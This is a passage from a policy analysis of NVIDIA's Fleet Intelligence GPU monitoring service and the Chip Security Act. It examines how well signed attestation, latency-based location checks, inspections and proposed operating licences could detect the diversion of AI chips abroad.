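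Unsigned data can also be wrong without anyone cheating. The release notes list a bug that gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number in the inventory, and another that kept the agent from sending its first report if one of a server's GPUs was invisible to NVML. NVIDIA fixed the second bug by having the agent report the GPUs it can see. That is the right choice for maintenance, but an eight-GPU server with one GPU missing might then look like a working seven-GPU server. An auditor would need to know how many GPUs each server had when NVIDIA delivered it.

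### The evidence about location

NVIDIA wants overseas neoclouds to use the service partly to prove where their chips are. The GPU's signature proves which chip answered a request, but not where the chip was. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. The telemetry comes from the host, and the delays depend on the network connection.

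The dashboard also groups servers by "compute zone", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as a set of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country. The operator supplies the zone's name. In the first versions, customers assigned servers to zones on the website, and since version 1.4.2 they have given the zone to the agent during installation, as NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took these zones to mean that the software can detect where a GPU is, but a label such as "Singapore" records only where the operator says the server is.

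NVIDIA may well combine these clues with others it hasn't described. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not specified how it will verify location during audits.

### Hopper GPUs without attestation

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but its integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA later added monitoring for Ampere and Ada data-centre cards, such as the A100 and L40S, but does not document attestation support for them either. An operator with a cluster of H100s or A100s could therefore appear on the dashboard without sending any GPU-signed evidence.

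An H100 can sign attestation reports, so a missing key doesn't explain the gap. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation* states that attestation in Fleet Intelligence applies to servers that are not in confidential-computing mode, and Hopper GPUs may be able to provide the necessary evidence only in confidential-computing mode. Or perhaps NVIDIA didn't think older chips were worth the work. If the first explanation is right, NVIDIA would have to change either Hopper's firmware or the service to close the gap.

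NVIDIA's installation guide doesn't support running Fleet Intelligence and confidential computing on the same server, and this restriction also affects newer servers. If a bank renting Blackwell GPUs wanted confidential computing, the cloud company would have to prove the GPUs' identity another way, such as through the attestation that confidential computing already includes. A regulator who required both on the same server would be requiring an unsupported setup.

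The older GPUs matter for export controls because they are still powerful. A buyer who obtained 16,000 H100s today could repeat Meta's Llama 3 training run. An inspector can still visit an H100 cluster and read the serial numbers, or ask the operator to run a separate attestation under confidential computing. Both take more effort than an automatic daily check, and the inspector would have to arrange them.

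### From an option to a requirement

NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and described the data as "customer managed". At the time, it was also denying that its GPUs contained kill switches or tracking hardware. Tom's Hardware pointed out that optional software might do little against smugglers, who would have no reason to install it.

NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026, free to owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs and to cloud tenants. Its announcement focused on faults, energy use and idle hardware, and named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN among the early users. A company that installs the agent to keep its GPUs busy has little reason to falsify the readings, so unsigned telemetry was hardly a problem for that purpose.

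The November 2026 requirement put the same software to a different use. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will require non-US neoclouds to use it "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". They will use it to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where the chips are. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came just before Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was due to answer questions in Congress about how advanced chips had reached China.

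The requirement's scope and strictness are still unclear. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it covers "some" overseas providers that specialise in AI computing, while Martin writes of non-US neoclouds in general. According to TecnoAndroid, NVIDIA gave no effective date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what penalties it will impose.

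NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, so the service works on a large scale. But NVIDIA did not say how many GPUs the service ought to cover, so the figure is hard to judge. To use two invented totals, coverage would be 25 per cent if overseas neoclouds had 400,000 GPUs and all the enrolled ones belonged to them, and 5 per cent if they had 2 million. The real share could be lower than such a calculation suggests, because the 100,000 may include GPUs in the United States, where Lambda is based.

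Fewer GPUs are enrolled in Fleet Intelligence than NVIDIA says it runs itself. In its post on general availability, the company said it had drawn on its experience of running "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in its DGX Cloud service. TecnoAndroid adds that the number of enrolled GPUs shows how widely customers use the tool, but doesn't measure how well it prevents diversion. A useful measure of that would be how many missing chips the tool had helped to find, but NVIDIA has not published such a figure.

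### When a server stops reporting

The agent sends a small signal with each batch of data to show that it is running. The dashboard shows when each machine was last online and, since version 1.8, a chart of the share of machines online over the past ten days. When the service was optional, a missing signal was at most a maintenance problem, because customers could remove the agent without explaining why.

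When reporting is required, the same silence can be a breach. NVIDIA could ask the operator for an explanation, send someone to the site, or refuse to sell it more chips. The Commerce Department could investigate or deny an export licence. The requirement mainly adds these consequences. The software has the same technical weaknesses as before, and the operator can still block every message.

Agents often stop reporting, however, and usually for innocent reasons. The release notes mention a fault in which an unresponsive driver also prevented the agent from sending data. Networks fail, and operators take servers offline for repairs. If all 100,000 GPUs were in eight-GPU servers, and 1 per cent of those servers were silent at any moment, 125 of the 12,500 servers would be silent. Nobody could inspect 125 sites every day, or even phone all the owners.

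How long a server goes without reporting is more informative. If most repairs take less than a week, a regulator could require an explanation after seven days and a photograph or a visit after fourteen. It could also look for patterns, such as 40 servers in one building that stop reporting on the same night and never resume. These deadlines would give an honest operator time for repairs, but a smuggler could ship a GPU to another country within the fourteen days. With a shorter deadline, inspectors would waste more visits on broken servers.

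The records also have to last until someone examines them. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, but customers can change this period. Since version 1.7, they can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time. This doesn't necessarily hide a missing server, because NVIDIA keeps an audit trail of the removals and the machines still appear in inventory reports. If a rule relied on these records, NVIDIA or the regulator would have to control the retention period. Alerts about lost connections would also have to reach someone other than the customer, who can mute them for the entire fleet.

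A data centre cut off from outside networks would always look silent. The agent's offline mode writes telemetry to files that the operator could deliver by hand, but those files would be unsigned and easy to edit. To get reliable evidence from such a site, an inspector would have to bring a fresh nonce and return with the GPUs' signed replies.

An operator who wants to avoid suspicion has a reason to keep the agent running and send false data. Unsigned telemetry would not expose this, because the host can generate readings for a GPU that has been removed from the site. The daily integrity check makes the deception much harder on Blackwell, because the missing GPU has to sign a fresh nonce. Fleet Intelligence has no comparable check on Hopper.

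Site visits help with both generations. Suppose an operator claims to have 10,000 GPUs but has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector picks 50 at random from the operator's list and asks to see each one. The chance that all 50 are present is about:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

The inspector would therefore have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing GPU after examining only 0.5 per cent of the list. On Blackwell GPUs, the inspector could also request an integrity check on the spot and match the signed identities to the list, which would guard against false serial-number labels. This works best if the inspector chooses the sample after arriving, because an operator who knew the sample a week earlier might borrow the missing GPUs back.

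As with vGPU licences, the fear of losing NVIDIA as a supplier would restrain an established neocloud more than a company set up to resell one large shipment. Even if an inspector finds a gap, the agent can't disable the missing chips, so they would keep working for their new owner. Under Petrie's licence, by contrast, diverted chips would stop working unless they received a fresh licence, even if nobody found them.

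Operators choose which servers to enrol. A GPU that was never enrolled sends the service no signal, so a loss of signal can't reveal that it has been diverted. A smuggler has no reason to install the agent, and the reported requirement doesn't cover every lawful buyer. A university, a bank or an American neocloud could buy the same GPUs without having to enrol them, and some of those could later be diverted.

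NVIDIA could look for absent GPUs by comparing its sales records with the identities of enrolled chips. If it shipped 5,000 Blackwell GPUs to a neocloud and only 4,200 had passed an integrity check, it could ask about the other 800. That comparison would be much more useful than the total of 100,000. It might be difficult because GPUs often reach the final customer through server makers and resellers, and each would have to pass on accurate records. It would also miss GPUs whose buyers had no duty to enrol.

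Even a complete and accurate inventory wouldn't show who uses the chips. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any hardware. US rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and NVIDIA said it would apply them worldwide. Martin says the rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. A neocloud in Malaysia could pass every integrity check and keep every GPU in its authorised building while renting them all to a banned customer.

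## The Chip Security Act and the choice of placement

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement is a company policy that NVIDIA could relax at any time. The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a legal condition for sending advanced AI chips abroad, but it doesn't specify where the code should run. The bill defines a "chip security mechanism" as "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" or physical, so a user-space agent, GPU firmware and in-person checks of serial numbers could all qualify.

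The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, and that the last approval it needed had come the day before from Senator Tim Scott. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill's chances were good. However, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed the bill. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little, but the final wording could still differ from earlier versions.

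### How the bill changed between 2025 and 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a much longer version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill in June 2026.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on exported chips within 180 days | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a banned destination, within one year |
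| Reports of diversion and tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require reports |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Methods the study must cover | Tamper prevention, workload verification, altering illicitly acquired chips | Tamper prevention, and others that Commerce chooses |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

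In August 2025, a version in the U.S. House (2025) had already moved the first deadline to one year but still made reporting mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* quotes a congressional summary that still described reporting as mandatory.

The main duty also became more flexible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text as requiring reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". In the June text, the duty applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department itself will make.

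The June text lists four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- regular "attestations" by a US-headquartered company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- "ping-based" verification, in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip through secure software or firmware
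- other mechanisms that Commerce thinks can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

In the bill, an attestation is a company's statement about its chips. Elsewhere in chip security, the word means a report signed by the chip. The Commerce Department can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might only have to attest to the chips in its Malaysian data centre, while a new local company might have to answer pings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, presents audits as a way to protect offline data centres, which a ping couldn't reach.

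If the June text became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have to tell Congress by 30 July which mechanisms it planned to propose. It would have until 28 September to publish draft regulations and until 1 January 2028 to issue the final rule. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and Commerce could take up to two more years to require them. Rehman considers these periods far too long, but notes that they are upper limits.

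The newer study omits the two subjects that matter most for placement. Workload verification would need trustworthy readings from the GPU, and altering a stolen chip would need code that the thief couldn't remove. Both would have given Commerce a reason to look closely at signed firmware. Commerce can still study them, but the June text no longer requires it to.

### Verifying a chip's location

A ping-based check relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. It could work like this:

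1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the GPU a fresh random number.
2. The GPU signs the number with a key held inside the chip and returns it.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

distance ≤ 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 750 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the GPU look farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light.

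With a plain agent, the check doesn't work because any computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. If the reply needs the GPU's signature, that computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait, and the added delay reveals that the GPU is not in Singapore. An agent that passes along the GPU's signed reply can therefore meet this duty even though the operator controls the agent.

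The calculation must also account for the time the GPU takes to sign, but the landmark can safely subtract only the shortest possible signing time. If signing takes anywhere from 100 to 120 milliseconds, a GPU that takes the full 120 could appear up to 3,000 kilometres farther away than it is. Repeating the ping and using the fastest reply would help. Firmware designed to answer quickly would also help, which is a practical reason to put this part of the check inside the GPU.

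The location check reveals little about the customer. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, measurements from several landmarks give only a rough position, which is enough to tell whether a chip is still in the country it was exported to.

An operator who extracted the GPU's key could still cheat by having the computer in Singapore sign for the absent chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

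The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is persuasive if every GPU has its own key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A smuggler might be willing to extract the keys from eight GPUs, but extracting 10,000 would be much more work.

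The operator can also simply leave a ping unanswered, whether an agent or GPU firmware handles it.

### Reporting diversion and tampering

The 2025 text required export licence holders to report a diverted chip if they obtained "credible information" about it. A licence holder that never checked on its chips might have nothing to report, and a missing ping would hardly be credible evidence of smuggling.

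The June text would instead let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a banned destination, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. If a mechanism stopped responding for longer than that, the failure would have to be reported, which is an improvement for any check that the operator can switch off. But Commerce would not have to adopt this rule, and if it did, it would still have to decide who reports.

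That decision matters more than where the code is placed. A smuggler won't report its own missing chips, even if told to. A chipmaker that runs the landmark servers would notice when chips stopped responding and could report it without the operator's help. In early November 2026, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from all users of Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

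Tampering is harder to detect than absence. The June text covers attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a mechanism, and much of this could happen on the host, where the GPU can't observe it. For an operator who doesn't cooperate, the placements compare as follows:

| Duty | Plain agent | Agent carrying signed evidence | Signed GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify location | No, the host can invent the answer | Yes, if a landmark times the signed reply, but the operator can refuse to answer | Yes, perhaps more precisely, but the operator can still refuse |
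| Report diversion | No, the host can keep sending normal reports | Only through late or missing replies | Only through late or missing replies, unless the GPU stops without contact |
| Reveal tampering | No, an edited agent can report that all is well | Reveals changed GPU firmware, but not changes to the host | Could also record attacks on the GPU itself, but the operator can withhold the record |

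Firmware could, for example, keep a signed count of failed attempts to load altered code. Intel's On Demand processors kept a similar count of rejected keys and licences, but it reset to zero whenever the power went off. A useful tamper record would have to survive a restart.

Firmware therefore adds little to signed evidence for these three duties. Its main advantage is that it could stop the GPU when messages stop, and the bill avoids requiring that. The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, *geofencing* (making a chip work only in permitted places) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The last exclusion also rules out a duty to use the tamper-proof hardware that the Foundation for American Innovation considers more robust.

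It is less clear whether Commerce could choose a lock on its own initiative. Saying the Act doesn't "direct" something is weaker than banning it, and the later studies may cover any method of preventing "unauthorized use". A future administration could argue that a compute licence is one such method. Chipmakers would probably reply that Congress named kill switches because it did not want them.

Inspections can meet the location duty without any code, but an uncooperative operator could prepare for them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice.

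### The dispute over feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale.

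Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gives a different account of NVIDIA's position. He told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives said of the proposed measures in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so this account relies on the memory of a politician who supports the bill.

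Foster and the association could both be right. NVIDIA may be able to build a location check that nobody has yet tested against operators trying to defeat it. Feasibility also depends on the mechanism. Audits are feasible, and Blackwell GPUs already send signed evidence through Fleet Intelligence. A ping that works on every exported chip, including older models, would be harder. NVIDIA's decision in late November to require overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but doesn't show that the tracking is reliable.

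In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that a ping-based system was the cheapest option. The Argentine news site Infobae reported this finding, citing *MIT Technology Review*, which also considered pings the hardest option to evade. The cost ranking is plausible because another ping costs almost nothing once the servers and software exist, whereas every inspection needs people. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. If 500 sites each needed two inspections a year at an invented price of $10,000 a visit, the inspections would cost $10 million a year.

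The official estimate covers only part of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that requiring companies to supply information would cost them less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for private-sector mandates. The latter estimate excludes the cost of putting a mechanism on licensed chips, because the relevant law does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

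Ten employees would also have to write regulations, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters, so they could not investigate many servers that fail to report. Even an inexpensive check could take up a lot of staff time if it often raised false alarms, and Commerce would depend on chipmakers to sort faults from suspicious cases.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Act could help officials discover that a chip had reached China, but it gives them no way to switch the chip off. According to Infobae, Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online.

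Because the operator controls the host, Foster's plan would have to put both the test and the power to stop the chip inside the GPU, as in Petrie's proposals. That is the kind of control the June text was drafted to avoid requiring, and it would revive the objection that a lock could stop the wrong chips.

If the new bill defined "going online" as connecting to an outside network, an operator could train a model on an isolated cluster without triggering the test. To prevent this, the bill would have to make the licence a condition for computing at all.

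The current text of the Act, from June, allows Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. A licensing office would need such a record to know which licences to stop renewing when chips disappeared.
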